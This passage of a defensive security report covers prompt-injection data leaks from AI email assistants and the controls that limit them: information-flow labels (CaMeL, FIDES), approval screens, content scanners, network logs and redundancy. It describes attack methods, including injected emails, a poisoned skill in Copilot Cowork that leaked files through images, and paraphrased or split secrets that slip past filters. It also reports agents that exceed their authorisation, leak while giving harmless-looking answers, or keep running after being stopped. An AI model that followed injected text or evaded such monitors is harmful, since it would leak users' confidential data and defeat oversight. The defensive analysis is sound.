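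In the finance assistant example, suppose the director, the chief executive and the auditor may read the forecast; the director and the supplier may read the supplier's email, which is untrusted; and the director, the accounts staff and the supplier may read the supplier's payment schedule. The table shows what happens to five messages.

| Message | Who may read all its sources | Where the address came from | Result |
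|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast to the auditor | Director, chief executive, auditor | Company address book | Sent |
| Answer about payment dates to the supplier | Director, supplier | Supplier database | Sent |
| Forecast to the supplier, whose email says the director agreed | Director | Supplier database | Refused under the reader rule |
| Payment dates to a new address given in the supplier's email | Director, supplier | Supplier's email | Refused under the trust rule |
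| Forecast to a new lawyer at the director's request | Director, chief executive, auditor | Director's request | Refused, unless the director may make exceptions |

The forecast stays inside the company even when the model acts on the supplier's false claim. The trust rule matters most when the company allows exceptions. If the director may release the forecast to someone new, the software has to verify that the request and the address came from the director. Otherwise someone could claim the same exception in an email.

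The system that Costa and colleagues built applies a looser version of the reader rule to tools that send data. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) explains that the system permits a message that satisfies either the reader rule or a trust rule, which requires that no untrusted text has influenced the decision to send. This lets users send confidential material deliberately, but it also lets an agent attach the wrong workbook by mistake, as long as nothing untrusted was involved. A company that wants to prevent mistakes as well as attacks should require both rules for its most sensitive files.

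Software cannot easily trace which sources a message draws on, because a model mixes everything in its context. It has to assume that each word the model writes may depend on every text the model has read. After the assistant reads one supplier's email, all its later messages inherit that email's labels. The assistant can then no longer send the auditor the forecast, even if the forecast has nothing to do with the email. Two systems from 2025, CaMeL and FIDES, reduce this problem by keeping most outside text away from the model that plans the work.

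### CaMeL: planning before reading

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), from Google DeepMind, builds on Willison's Dual LLM pattern, which splits the agent into a planner and a reader. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) credits the CaMeL researchers with finding a flaw in that pattern. Suppose the agent has to send Bob a document, and the planner asks the reader to find his address in some meeting notes. An attacker who can edit the notes can supply a different address, and the document would go to the attacker even though the plan hasn't changed.

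Suppose the director asks the finance assistant to send the auditor the forecast and says that the auditor's address is in the meeting notes. CaMeL would handle the request as follows:

1. The planning model reads only the director's request. It writes a short program in a restricted form of the Python language, with steps that open the notes, find the address, fetch the forecast and send it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. The planning model does not see the results.
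3. To find the address, the interpreter passes the notes to a second, quarantined model. This model has no tools and must answer in a fixed format, in this case an email address.
4. The interpreter tags every value with its sources and permitted readers. The address inherits the tag of the notes, which an outsider may have edited.
5. Before it calls the send tool, the interpreter runs a policy, a short piece of code that reads the tags and allows or denies the call. If the address is not one the company already trusts, the software can ask the director to confirm it.

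An injection in the notes can change the address, which the policy then checks, but it cannot add a step to the program. Willison called CaMeL the first defence against injection that claimed strong guarantees, and liked that it did not rely on more AI to provide them. But the guarantees depend on how good the policies are, and the CaMeL paper says that injection is "not fully solved" because users have to write and maintain the policies and may tire of approving exceptions.

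Google DeepMind tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark that simulates office, travel, banking and Slack work. The version in the Microsoft tests has 97 user tasks and 36 attacker goals, which it plants in text the agent reads. The CaMeL paper says the system "effectively solves" the benchmark. That describes its security better than its usefulness, since *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) puts its task completion at 67%.

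### FIDES: hiding text until the agent needs it

FIDES, the Microsoft system that Costa and colleagues describe, lets the model plan as it goes. The software keeps a label for the model's whole context, which starts as trusted because it contains only the user's request and the developer's instructions. The agent then repeats these steps:

1. The model calls a tool, such as a mailbox search, and the software labels each part of the result.
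2. If a part is less trusted than the context, the software stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model may see that an email arrived and when, but not what it says.
3. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading it, for instance to put a supplier's text into a report. It can also ask a quarantined model to summarise the text, and the software stores that answer in a new variable with the same label.
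4. If the model has to read the text itself, it can open the variable. The context then becomes untrusted, and the agent may do less from that point on.
5. Before each tool call, the software checks the labels against the policy and refuses any call that breaks it.

The table gives AgentDojo results for FIDES and an ordinary agent, both running on GPT-4o. The injection counts come from tests with attacks, and the completion rates from tests without them.

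| Agent | Successful injections | Office tasks completed | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policy | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with policy | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, no policy | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES with policy | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The policy stopped every attack on both agents, but FIDES completed more tasks under it. Averaged over the four areas, the ordinary agent completed 84% of tasks without the policy and 42% with it, while FIDES completed 50% with it. Hiding text alone was not enough, since 21 injections succeeded against FIDES when nothing prevented the model from opening a variable and continuing. The researchers counted no successful attacks under the policy after excluding cases they judged the benchmark had miscounted. FIDES with the policy had three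 such cases, all in Slack. Some of the excluded cases were attacks the software had blocked, and others were actions the policy permitted, such as a Slack message that revealed nothing confidential.

Better models complete more tasks under these restrictions. FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks under the policy with OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from 2024, compared with 41% with GPT-4o. Across all tasks, its lead over the ordinary agent with the same policy grew from 8 percentage points with GPT-4o to 16 with o1. Costa and colleagues found that GPT-4o often confused variable names or opened text it did not need. Current models are much stronger than either, so a system like FIDES could probably complete more tasks in late 2026.

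### What labels cost and what they miss

Both systems need accurate labels, and most companies do not have them. AgentDojo had none either, so Costa and colleagues added their own. They treated an email's sender and recipients as its permitted readers, although someone may have shared it more widely. They marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used that field. A company can't do the same because it doesn't know which attacks it will face, and a single wrong label can let an attack through. The zero in the table is therefore evidence only that the rules work when the labels are right.

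The finance assistant example shows how detailed the labels need to be. If the company keeps its payment schedules in one spreadsheet that only staff may read, the reader rule blocks an honest answer about payment dates. The company then has to split the spreadsheet by supplier or ask the director to approve each answer. It also has to write policies for every tool. Tallam and Miller warn that an organisation with hundreds of connected services could end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules. They suggest reserving the full checks for actions that are irreversible or visible outside the organisation, such as sending email.

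Some tasks cannot be planned without reading untrusted text. If the director says, "Deal with the requests in this morning's mail", the steps depend on what strangers have written. In CaMeL, the program can include branches for situations that the planner foresaw, but the planner cannot read an email and add new steps. FIDES lets the planner read the email, but then blocks many actions. Costa and colleagues found that such tasks make up 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks and 10% of its travel tasks, but about 43% of its Slack tasks and 44% of its banking tasks. Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and do what it says, which is the behaviour an injection exploits. An assistant that pays invoices would face this problem far more often than one that summarises mail.

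A partial solution is to show the planner only a very short answer. The quarantined model reads the email and outputs either a yes or no, such as whether the email contains a meeting request, or one task from a short list. An attacker can still influence the answer, but one word can't carry new instructions. If "forward the attachment" is on the list, the attacker may be able to trigger it, so the software must still check where the attachment goes.

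Labels on data also miss information that the agent reveals through its behaviour. Suppose the director asks the assistant to accept a supplier's meeting only if the forecast shows a profit. The reply contains no figures, but a supplier who knows the condition learns something about the forecast. Costa and colleagues chose not to track these indirect leaks in FIDES because tracking them would block too much ordinary work. Garby (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, points out a similar gap in CaMeL, which can fail to label a result when a secret causes the program to skip a branch. Tallam and Miller add that secrets can affect the number of requests an agent makes, its error messages and its timing. These leaks carry much less data than an attached workbook, so most companies should secure the direct routes first.

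CaMeL and FIDES also assume that the tools are honest, so neither would have stopped the Postmark package.

### Systems that followed in 2026

Kolluri and colleagues, also at Microsoft, argue that defenses like FIDES should be compared with an agent that asks a person before every risky action, since many real products work that way. Their agent, Prudentia, builds on FIDES but tells the planning model about the labels and rules so that the model can avoid steps that would need approval. On AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini, Prudentia completed 59.1% of tasks without asking anyone, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for an ordinary agent that needed approval for every risky action. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed about half as many approvals as FIDES over the whole benchmark (19.2 against 36.8) but completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%).

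Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for a text instead of approving each action that follows from it. If a colleague's email lists ten tasks, the user answers one question instead of ten. But one careless answer then allows all ten actions. The researchers simulated the approvals and assumed that a person would judge them correctly, so the tests do not measure how often real users would vouch for a malicious email.

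*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, September 2026) adds a check before CaMeL's program runs. It turns the program into a map of every path it could take and uses a model checker, a tool from formal verification, to look for a path that breaks a rule. One rule forbids an agent from sending a direct message to an untrusted recipient. If the program takes an address from a chat channel and sends a message to it, CaMeLoT can reject the program before any tool has run and give the planner the offending path so it can try again. CaMeL can also stop the message, but only once the program reaches the send step. Rules that depend on actual values, such as who may read a particular file, still can't be checked until then. CaMeLoT simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe programs.

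### The Rule of Two as a simpler alternative

A company that cannot label its data can instead apply Meta's Rule of Two, under which an unsupervised agent never combines untrusted text, private data and the ability to change or send things in one session. The finance assistant could summarise the morning's mail in one session, with no way to send anything. In a new session with an empty context, it could send the forecast to the auditor without reading any outside text. Meta also allows some changes to an agent's permissions within a session. For example, an agent could browse the web and then gain access to internal systems, provided the software permanently turns off the agent's outside communication before granting that access.

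Separate sessions protect the company only if nothing untrusted passes between them. If the morning session saves a summary that quotes the supplier's email, the next session must treat the summary as untrusted too. The rule also doesn't help with a task that needs all three at once, such as reading the supplier's email, checking the payment schedule and sending a reply. A person has to approve the agent's actions in that case, and Meta acknowledges that someone may approve a warning without reading it.

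In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) welcomed the rule as the best practical advice available. The article also discusses a study in which researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere attacked 12 published defences against injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to get past a model's safeguards). Their adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the success rates originally reported for the majority were near zero. Willison saw this as a reason to restrict what agents can do until better defences exist.

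Willison later criticised Meta's diagram for marking the combination of untrusted text and the ability to change things as "safe". An agent hijacked by injected text can still delete records or send fraudulent messages, even if it has no private data. One of the rule's authors agreed, and the team revised the diagram to present the rule as a minimum standard. The objection matters less for data theft, because an agent without private data has little to leak. A more serious weakness for an email agent is that Meta treats an agent that can send only to trusted recipients as unable to communicate with the outside. That is true only if the list of trusted recipients has none of the flaws that affected Cowork and Salesforce.

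### Lockdown Mode, a product that restricts channels

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode applies the same idea to ChatGPT by closing channels instead of labelling data. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it for organisations in February, and OpenAI extended it to personal accounts in June. The mode limits web browsing to stored copies of pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. It also turns off Deep Research and Agent Mode, restricts images in answers, stops ChatGPT from downloading files, and prevents code written in its Canvas editor from using the network. These restrictions cover many of the channels that ShadowLeak and the attacks on Microsoft's Copilot used.

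Lockdown Mode makes ChatGPT less capable. Search results may be out of date, and the agent features that make ChatGPT useful for longer tasks are unavailable. OpenAI says most users do not need the mode and recommends it for people such as executives and security teams. In its help page, *Lockdown Mode*, OpenAI also says the mode does not guarantee that data cannot leak. The mode doesn't cover network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and users with personal accounts can turn it off for a single chat.

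The mode's effect on email depends on the type of account. On personal and small-business accounts, it blocks actions in connected apps that conflict with its protections. In larger organisations, it does not automatically disable connected apps, so an administrator who leaves a mail app's send action enabled also leaves that channel open. OpenAI advises administrators against allowing actions in a trusted app if an attacker might see the result, and urges caution even if only trusted people can. By that standard, an administrator could let the finance assistant save drafts in the director's mailbox, but should not let it send mail to any address it chooses.

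## Checking messages before they go and noticing leaks afterwards

If the finance assistant can only save drafts, the director decides whether to send each message. If it can send mail itself, the company can still have a person or a program check some messages first. This check can stop messages that a recipient limit allows, such as an email that sends the forecast to a listed supplier. But people and programs both miss many harmful messages, so the company also needs records that reveal leaks afterwards.

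### What an approver needs to see

Many agents ask their user for approval before taking a risky action. The request usually describes only the next step, which can look harmless when the problem lies in an earlier one. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. Injected text in a supplier's note gets the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so the user can't spot the problem without knowing where the file's contents came from.

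To find out how much extra information helps, the researchers divided 80 volunteers into four groups and gave each group a different approval screen. Each person judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions.

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
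| The exact details of the tool call as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's original instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the data's origin linked to the pending action | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. The linked screen contained the same facts as the full log. People approved 29 of 120 harmful requests with the linked screen and 39 of 120 with the full log, a difference that could be due to chance. When the harm depended on a chain of several steps, they approved 7 of 30 requests with either screen. People using the best screen still approved about one harmful request in four.

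For an email, the approver should see at least:

- the full address of every recipient, including blind copies, with a mark beside any address the company has never written to
- each attachment, in a form the approver can open
- the sources of the text and attachments, such as "contains figures from the quarterly forecast"
- the user's original request

Showing approvers the full address matters because agents sometimes guess it. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes test runs in which agents should have looked up Maria Rodriguez's address, which was at angsanacapital.com. Six times, an agent wrote to an address at angsana.com instead. An approver who saw only her name would have had no reason to object.

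Software has to take these details from the tool call and its own records, because an agent compromised by prompt injection may describe a message falsely. It should also tie the approval to the exact message, so that the agent can't swap the attachment after the director approves it.

### How habit weakens approval

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve nearly every request. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports an approval rate of 93%, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97%. Most commands are safe, so a high approval rate does not prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

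The study concerned coding commands, and the testers had no projects of their own at risk. Anthropic also used the result to justify replacing most approvals with an automated checker, which blocked 89% of the same commands. But academic studies of everyday office tasks also find that people approve much of what they should refuse. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Those who judged every action separately approved 40% of the overreaching actions (96 of 238).

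Anthropic's testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands, far more than the participants in either academic study did. This may be partly because each tester saw only one dangerous command in a whole session, while more than a third of the requests in the academic studies were harmful. A finance director might go months without seeing a malicious message, and would probably be even less alert.

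Asking less often does not necessarily help. Another group in Yan's study set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for categories of action such as sending information or deleting something. They saw 10.9 requests on average instead of 18, but about 60% of the excessive actions went ahead. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved most of the excessive actions they were asked about. For anything the company never wants the assistant to do, blocking it outright is safer than asking.

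Software should also not treat a run of approvals as a sign of trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to keep working. Some users stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported file incidents involving agents. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request gave too little information to judge.

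### Which messages should need approval

The director's attention is limited, so the company should reserve it for messages that are both risky and hard for software to judge. For the finance assistant, these would include any message to a new outside address, any attachment sent outside the company, and any exception to the rules on who may read a file. A short reply to a known supplier could go without approval if it draws on no confidential information. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of individual requests. They may reject plans for reasons other than safety, but the gap suggests people think harder about a few large decisions than about many small ones.

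Products often let users turn off approval requests. According to Microsoft, Copilot Cowork shows a preview of a draft email beside a button to send it. A menu on that button has two further options: "Don't ask again" skips approval for similar actions in the rest of the conversation, and "Approve All" accepts every waiting request at once. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) warns that such options silently widen what the agent may do. If the director chooses "Don't ask again" for a harmless reply, the agent could include the forecast in its next email and send it without asking. PromptArmor's *Securing Microsoft Copilot Cowork* (2026), a guide for administrators, recommends prohibiting "Don't ask again" for sending mail, posting in Teams and scheduling meetings.

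### An exemption that failed in Copilot Cowork

According to Microsoft's documentation, Cowork asked permission before sending an email or posting in Teams. But it sent messages to its own user without asking, and the user could not change this. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* details the resulting leak, which Willison (2026) publicised on 26 May.

The demonstration used a skill (a file of instructions for a recurring task) that the user had found online. Five of its 81 lines were injected text. When the user asked for a recap of the week, Cowork sent them a Teams message containing remote images. The image addresses included download links to the user's files, so opening the message sent those links to the attacker. Cowork never asked for approval, and its activity view did not show the message's contents.

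The attack worked in all five trials. It also worked when PromptArmor selected Claude Opus 4.7, then one of the strongest models. Opus leaked more documents than the automatic setting did because it searched more thoroughly. Five trials of one attack can't give a reliable success rate, but they show that using a capable model didn't make up for the missing control.

Exempting messages sent to the user seems reasonable, since users may read their own files, but remote images in those messages can send data to an outside server. Requiring approval would be a weak remedy, because a user who had just asked for a recap would probably approve it. A stronger rule would exempt a message only after software had removed everything in it that could contact an outside server.

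Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork is now generally available* (2026) reports that more than half of the Fortune 500 were using Cowork when it left preview on 16 June. According to the August version of Microsoft's *Get started with Cowork*, Cowork requires approval for "actions involving other people", such as sending emails. It is unclear whether this includes a message to oneself, so customers should test it. According to the same page, Cowork may collect approvals for a scheduled task when the user sets it up, so that the task can later run unattended. In that case, the user approves a message before the agent has read the text that might change it.

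### Scanning the contents of messages

Content inspection does not depend on anyone's attention. Microsoft's version, Purview, uses several methods that are typical of such products.

Pattern matching looks for data with a fixed format. Microsoft's software combines a pattern with supporting evidence, such as a nearby keyword or a checksum, a calculation that rules out most random numbers. Microsoft's *Learn about sensitive information types* gives the example of an Argentine identity number, which the software recognises by eight digits in the form 12.345.678 and a related keyword within 250 characters. This works for identity and card numbers, but a profit forecast has no fixed format to match.

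Document fingerprinting recognises a document by its wording. As Microsoft's *Detect sensitive information documents using Document Fingerprinting* explains, a company uploads a standard form, and the software records its pattern of words and looks for matching documents in outgoing mail. The software could recognise the forecast if the company always used the same template with enough text in it. According to Microsoft's *Implement document fingerprinting*, the method misses password-protected files, files that contain only images, files that lack some of the form's text, and files over 4 MB. Microsoft's tuning advice adds that even a changed footer can prevent an exact match. A company can accept partial matches instead, but will get more false alarms.

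A sensitivity label is a mark such as "Confidential" attached to a file. The mail server reads the label and applies a rule, such as blocking confidential files from leaving the company. Labels only help if they are applied, so PromptArmor's guide recommends having software label files automatically. Because a label is attached to the file, it may not carry over when the assistant copies three figures from a labelled workbook into the text of an email. Information-flow control avoids this problem by tracking the data through the agent.

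An injected agent can get past all of these methods by changing the form of what it sends. In *The Framing Gap*, a simple code hid a secret from a filter. The agent can also paraphrase, as in "We expect profit to fall by about a third", which reveals the forecast without repeating any of its text. Or it can send one monthly figure in each of twelve ordinary-looking replies, and a scanner that examines each message separately finds nothing to block.

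### Why most alarms are false

Leaks are rare, so even an accurate scanner produces mostly false alarms. Suppose one in 10,000 outgoing messages is a leak, and the scanner detects 90% of leaks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages. In 10,000 messages, it will raise on average 0.9 real alarms and about 100 false ones, or about one real leak per 112 alarms.

In general, if r is the share of messages that are leaks, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

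rd / (rd + (1 − r)f).

The table shows what happens when the company changes one thing at a time.

| Scanner | Alarms per 10,000 messages | Alarms per real leak found |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 100.9 | 112 |
| Detects every leak | 101.0 | 101 |
| Flags only 0.1% of harmless messages | 10.9 | 12 |
| Scans only the 200 riskiest messages, which include the leak | 2.9 | 3 |

Reducing false alarms helps much more than catching the last 10% of leaks. At three minutes per alarm, staff using the original scanner would spend more than five hours on each leak they found. They would also get used to dismissing alarms, much as approvers do to clicking "yes". Scanning only risky messages, such as those with attachments going to new addresses, makes each alarm more likely to be a real leak but leaves the other 9,800 messages unchecked.

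Anthropic's checker for Claude Code, an example of what current software can achieve, is a language model that is given the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the text the agent has read, which might contain an injection. In Anthropic's tests, it blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by the company's staff and missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out. If those rates held for email and one message in 10,000 were a leak, about one alarm in 43 would be real. The checker also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent exceeded what its user had authorised, often because it treated something the user had said as permission.

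False alarms are less disruptive when the refusal goes back to the agent. Claude Code tells the agent why the checker blocked an action, and the agent usually finds another way to do the job. But an agent hijacked by a prompt injection may look for another way to leak data, so Claude Code stops the agent and calls in the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. An email agent could have a stricter limit, since it should rarely have several messages refused for containing confidential data.

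### Delays and volume limits

A hold keeps each message on the mail server for a set time, such as ten minutes, before sending it outside the company. This gives a person time to notice a wrong recipient and software time to detect a pattern that no single message shows. If the fifth message to a new address within ten minutes triggers an alarm, all five are still on the server and an administrator can delete them. A hold doesn't help if the alarm comes after the messages have left, or if nobody responds before then. The company can exempt mail to colleagues, so that the delay affects only messages it couldn't get back.

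A daily cap on new recipients, such as five, stops an attacker from using the assistant to send fraudulent invoices to hundreds of strangers in a morning. Data theft needs only one recipient, so the company should also limit how much data the assistant can send to each address.

The Copilot Studio attack shows how much such a limit could slow a theft. By Sharbat's estimate, each reply could carry about 100 rows of a file, so a file of 10,000 rows would take 100 replies. An agent that answered each outside address at most three times a day would need 34 days to leak the file to a single address. If the attacker could add five new addresses every day, the whole file would be out on the fourth day. The company would still have days to notice a theft that might otherwise take only hours. Volume limits would not protect the forecast, because all its figures fit in one message.

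### What network records reveal

Reading an agent's answers is a poor way to look for leaks, because an agent can leak data and still write a normal answer. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay (2026) measured how often this happens. Their agent automatically fetched a preview of any web page the user mentioned, and the user asked only for a summary. The researchers injected instructions into the page's title, description, main text or link text, telling the agent to send out a secret either whole or in four pieces. The agent reached the page either directly or through a redirect. The researchers ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times and recorded which requests reached a server standing in for the attacker's.

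Data reached that server in 423 of the 480 runs (88%). In 95% of these, the answer to the user looked harmless. The agent never contacted the server in 120 further runs with clean pages, so a request to it was a reliable sign of a leak. Network records show leaks that the answer doesn't mention, because data cannot reach an outside server without a request.

The test favoured the attacker because the agent ran on qwen2.5:7b, a small open-weight model, with the secret already in its context and almost no security instructions. The 88% is therefore weak evidence about current products. The mismatch between the agent's answer and its traffic is more likely to apply to them, since Copilot's answer didn't mention the attack in EchoLeak either.

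Splitting the secret made the attack less reliable but harder to recognise. Requests reached the attacker's server in 185 of 240 runs with a split secret, compared with 238 of 240 with a whole one. The share of runs in which the first request recognisably contained sensitive data fell from 96.7% to 26.3%. Lan and colleagues recommend examining a session's requests together and limiting how many requests an agent can make.

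The researchers also tested defences, with 30 runs for each. A security policy in the prompt still let 67% of attacks through, while an allow-list blocked them all. No data got past two content filters either, but that result is harder to interpret because the agent made far fewer attempts when the filters were on. The researchers suggested that it avoided suspicious data because of the monitoring, but the filters ran outside the model, and this doesn't explain how the agent could have known about them.

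For the finance assistant, the mail server's log is as important as the network log. The company should record:

- every tool call with its full details, and every file the assistant opened
- every approval, with what the approver saw
- every message as it left the mail server, with all its recipients and attachments
- every web request, with the full address

A device on the network can usually read only the server's name in an encrypted web request, so the software that makes the request has to record the rest. The company should store these records where the assistant cannot change them and few people can read them, because the records will contain much of the confidential material they help protect.

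### Responding to a suspected leak

The company should stop further losses before it investigates, and it should decide in advance who may switch the assistant off.

1. **Stop sending.** An administrator blocks the assistant's outgoing mail at the mail server and freezes any messages on hold. Telling the assistant to stop is not enough, because an injected agent may ignore the request. The administrator should keep the session and its records as evidence.

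2. **Revoke access.** The administrator cancels the assistant's logins to the mailbox, files and connected services, then removes any forwarding rules, public links and scheduled tasks it created. Closing the chat may leave programs running. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Controlled by Attacker, Bypassing Sandbox* describes a flaw, which Microsoft fixed in August 2026, that let an attack continue after the user had pressed the stop button. If the assistant could read login codes or password-reset links, the company should secure those accounts too.

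3. **Trace the messages.** Staff search the mail server's log for everything the assistant sent, including blind copies, and then check the other channels in the inventory. They also look for the email or file that started the leak, because the attacker may have sent it to colleagues whose assistants are still running.

4. **Establish what left.** Stored copies of messages and attachments show this directly. If the company has only a list of addresses and times, it may have to assume that the attacker received everything the assistant read in that session. If the data went to an honest person by mistake, staff should ask them to delete it.

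5. **Notify those who must know.** Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, a company that leaks personal data must notify the regulator without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach. It need not do so if the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights or freedoms at risk. If the risk is high, it must also tell the people affected.

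The GDPR's 72-hour reporting deadline may pass before staff have finished tracing the messages, so the company should report what it knows and add details later, as the GDPR allows. A leaked forecast without personal data falls outside the GDPR, but contracts may require the company to inform customers or lenders, sometimes in less than 72 hours. A company whose shares trade on a stock exchange should also ask its lawyers at once whether it has to publish the leaked figures.

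## How many independent controls should have to fail

Every type of control described so far has failed somewhere, so a company has to decide how many controls should have to fail before the finance assistant can leak the forecast. One is enough for routine correspondence, confidential files need two, and files whose leak would do the most damage need three. These numbers hold only if no single weakness can defeat more than one of the controls. Nuclear and chemical engineers have used such rules for decades, but they have often mistaken dependent controls for independent ones.

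### Rules from reactors, fuel plants and chemical works

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires a reactor's protection system to work despite any single failure. NRC (2021) defines a single failure as an event that stops a component from doing its safety job. If one event stops several components, that counts as one failure. Two pumps that run off the same cable therefore give no protection against a cut cable. The protection system must also keep its minimum redundancy while one component is out of service, and staff must be able to test each channel separately. Every reactor also needs two independent systems for controlling the chain reaction that work on different principles.

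NRC's *Item C-13* lists several kinds of multiple failure that the single-failure rule cannot predict, such as failures that occur when control and protection systems use the same sensor, or when one failure causes another.

Nuclear fuel plants follow a rule that fits an email agent more closely. Uranium or plutonium in the wrong quantity or shape can start an accidental chain reaction. Under the double contingency principle, at least two unlikely, independent and concurrent changes in process conditions must occur before such an accident is possible. NRC's *Nuclear Criticality Safety Performance Requirements and Double Contingency Principle* (2005) explains the terms:

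- A change is unlikely if staff expect it rarely or never during the life of the plant. Events that happen regularly do not count.
- Two changes are independent if neither causes the other or makes it more likely, and no credible event could cause both. Related actions by the same person usually fail this test.
- Two changes are concurrent if the effect of one lasts until the other occurs. They need not happen at the same moment.

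By this standard, a model's resistance to injection does not count as one of the two safeguards, because its failure is not unlikely if an attacker needs only 24 emails for an even chance of success. The definition of "concurrent" matters too, because controls on an agent can fail long before anyone attacks. For example, an expired domain on an allow-list remains a vulnerability until someone notices it. For the same reason, the NRC wants plants to find and repair failures in much less time than usually passes between them.

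The same guidance warns that two controls may be neither necessary nor sufficient. The principle is based on the number of events that must go wrong, and most processes have several routes to an accident, each of which needs its own protection. The guidance also favors engineered controls over administrative ones, which depend on people following a procedure.

Chemical engineers use layers of protection analysis to estimate the risk of each possible accident separately. They estimate how often something starts to go wrong, such as a tank overfilling, and multiply that frequency by each safeguard's probability of failing. The multiplication is valid only if the safeguards, or layers, are independent. According to the American Institute of Chemical Engineers' glossary entry *Independent Protection Layer*, neither the event that starts the accident nor the action of another layer may impair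 an independent layer. The plant must also maintain and audit the layer, secure access to it, and manage any changes to it.

Companies have often applied this definition badly. After a fuel tank overflowed and exploded at the Buncefield depot in England in 2005, *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) examined 15 analyses from British fuel sites. Many failed to show that their layers were independent, often because two layers appeared to use the same level sensor or controller. One analysis listed the failure of a tank gauge as a possible cause of an overfill and then counted that gauge's alarm as a safeguard.

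People are also hard to count as independent layers. HSE (2016), a presentation from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, notes that plant operators carry out both normal control and safety tasks. A finance director who asks the assistant to email a supplier and then approves the email is in a similar position, because a mistaken belief about the supplier would affect both the request and the approval.

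### What changes when an attacker causes the failures

*Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) argues that duplicating a defence helps against some attacks but not others. Security engineers often object that anyone who can defeat one defence can defeat two copies of it, because attackers, unlike random faults, look for the weakest combination of controls. The paper's example is the 13 root name servers, which help computers find addresses on the internet. If an attacker has to guess a different password for each server, 13 servers take about 13 times the effort of one. If all the servers have the same software flaw, the extra effort is minimal. If corrupting one server is enough to corrupt the whole set, adding servers gives the attacker more places to start.

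An attacker can also repeat an attack that worked. Littlewood and Strigini distinguish the time until the first intrusion from the rate of intrusions afterwards, because intruders may exploit a new hole intensively until someone closes it. An email that gets past all of the finance assistant's controls once will probably work again the next day, and perhaps at other companies that use the same product.

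They still recommend thinking in probabilities, because a defender does not know what an attacker will try. The numbers may be rough guesses, but the defender has to state assumptions to produce them, and they can show that one design is better than another over a wide range of guesses.

### Why counting controls misleads

Suppose two controls each miss one attack in ten. If their misses are independent, 1% of attacks get past both. Now suppose that a fifth of each control's misses, or 2% of all attacks, are attacks that every control of this kind misses. Each control also misses another 8% of attacks, and if these misses are independent, they coincide in 0.08², or 0.64%, of cases. In total, 2.64% of attacks get past both controls, more than twice as many as if all the misses were independent.

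In general, if n controls each miss a share q of attacks, and a fraction β of those misses is common to all of them, the share that gets past every control is about

βq + ((1 − β)q)ⁿ.

The table uses q = 10%.

| Number of controls | No shared misses | A fifth shared | Half shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.64% | 5.25% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.05% | 5.01% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 2.00% | 5.00% |

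If two controls share a fifth of their misses, adding a third control like them lowers the miss rate only from 2.64% to 2.05%, and adding more cannot bring it below 2%. Making the original two less alike works better. If they shared only a tenth of their misses, their combined miss rate would be 1.81%, which is lower than the rate for three of the more similar controls.

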